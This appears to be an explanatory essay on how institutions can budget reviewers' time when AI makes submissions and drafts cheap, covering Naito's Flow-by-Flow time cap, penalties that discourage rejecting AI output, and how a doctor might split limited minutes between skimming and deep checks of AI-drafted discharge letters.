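A hospital could limit how many letters a doctor may approve in a day. At ten minutes a letter, a doctor with two hours for this work could approve 12. But some letters take far longer to check than others, and a daily limit would count them all the same.

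Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposes limiting the total time instead. The proposal is for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit work and AI has made it cheap to submit a lot. It starts from a simple condition. If *V* is the number of items, *L* the time each needs for a proper review and *C* the time reviewers have, they can review everything properly only if

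*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

If the review load keeps growing by a fixed percentage each year, hiring more reviewers only delays the overload. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by log 2 / log 1.3, or about 2.6 years.

Under Flow-by-Flow, an institution would fix its review time at, say, 100 hours a week, and leave unfinished work for the following week. Software would estimate the burden of each submission by counting features such as pages, claims and references, without judging the content. In the simplest version, a patent application with twice the usual number of each would score 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Anyone who exceeded a set score or quota would have to spend time to get the submission into the queue, for example by waiting for hours at an office that checks identities. Naito doesn't recommend this wait as it stands, since it would be especially hard on disabled people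 and people who live far away. Naito uses it to show that an institution could slow down mass submissions without reading them or charging fees that rich applicants could easily pay.

Nobody has tried the whole design. In Naito's simulations, which used assumed inputs, the load typically exceeded the reviewers' capacity in the eighth year instead of the fifth. That advantage disappeared in most runs if applicants learned to get round the scoring within about six years.

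Evidence supports one part of the argument, that time per item matters. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less likely to be valid. There is also evidence that applicants adapt to limits. After the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

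Naito excludes hospitals with a fixed medical staff, because the number of letters there depends on the number of patients and the hospital can plan for it. A time limit could still be useful, since a shortage of attention that would otherwise be hidden would show up as a backlog of letters. As Naito suggests, the hospital could use its own records to find the daily workload at which errors begin to rise, and set the limit to stay below it. But a backlog also does harm if letters arrive after the tests they request are due.

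*Power to reject without penalty* is the easiest of these proposals to adopt. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to disregard a system's output, but it doesn't stop an employer from judging reviewers by how many items they clear. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people objected to wrong figures less often when they had to type in the right one, which suggests that even a small burden can discourage objections.

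Huang and colleagues' model illustrates how a penalty for rejecting work could discourage checking. In their main example, a detected error was worth 8 to the worker, and checking was worthwhile above an ability of about 0.18. If every rejection also lowers her payoff by 4, because she misses a target or annoys her manager, a detected error is worth only 4. The threshold doubles to about 0.36, and workers with abilities between the two values stop checking. Removing the penalty would make checking worthwhile for them again, but not for workers below the original threshold.

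### Three minutes each, or fifteen for a few?

Most organisations can't give every item a full check, so they have to decide how to divide reviewers' time. Suppose a doctor has 300 minutes to review 100 drafts, 10 of which contain a serious error. She can spend three minutes on every draft, or choose 20 and spend fifteen minutes on each.

If the 20 chosen drafts contain a share *q* of the faulty ones, the longer checks catch more errors when

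*q* × (catch rate in 15 minutes) > (catch rate in 3 minutes)

If she chooses at random, *q* is 20% on average. A fifteen-minute check then has to be more than five times as likely to catch an error as a three-minute one. The catch rates in the table are invented to illustrate what the choice depends on.

| Type of error and choice of drafts | Catch rate in 3 minutes | Catch rate in 15 minutes | Faulty drafts among the 20 | Caught at 3 minutes each | Caught at 15 minutes for 20 |
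|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses, random choice | 60% | 90% | 2 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Misleading summaries, random choice | 5% | 80% | 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Mixed errors, good flags | 40% | 80% | 7 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Mixed errors, poor flags | 40% | 80% | 3 | 4 | 2.4 |

Short checks are better for wrong doses, because comparing a dose with the drug chart takes seconds and the extra twelve minutes add little. They are nearly useless for misleading summaries, because the doctor can't read five days of notes in three minutes. If the errors are mixed, longer checks of the 20 flagged drafts are better at these catch rates only if those drafts include more than half of the faulty ones.

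Longer checks can also be better for finding a fault in the system. Suppose all ten misleading summaries have the same cause, such as a setting that leaves out the notes from the last day. The doctor has about an 84% chance of catching at least one of the ten if she fully checks 20 random drafts, compared with about 40% if she skims all 100. Once she has found one and traced the cause, the hospital can correct the setting for every later letter.

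She can also combine the two. Checking the doses, dates and tests in every draft for two minutes each takes 200 minutes, which leaves 100 minutes for ten-minute checks of ten drafts. If a program fills in the doses and dates from the record, she can spend less time on the short checks and more on the summaries.

The law doesn't always allow this choice. If the 100 items were loan refusals, a computer alone would have decided the 80 that the reviewer didn't open, and a European lender would need one of the exceptions in Article 22. But three minutes for each refusal might not count as meaningful involvement either, if the reviewer is supposed to consider everything relevant. The lender might then have to hire more reviewers or let the computer make fewer of the decisions.

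A discharge letter probably isn't a decision in this sense, so the hospital has more freedom. It still shouldn't put a doctor's signature on 80 letters she hasn't read. It could send them marked as unreviewed, with the name of someone to ring, so that the family doctor knows to check the dose himself.
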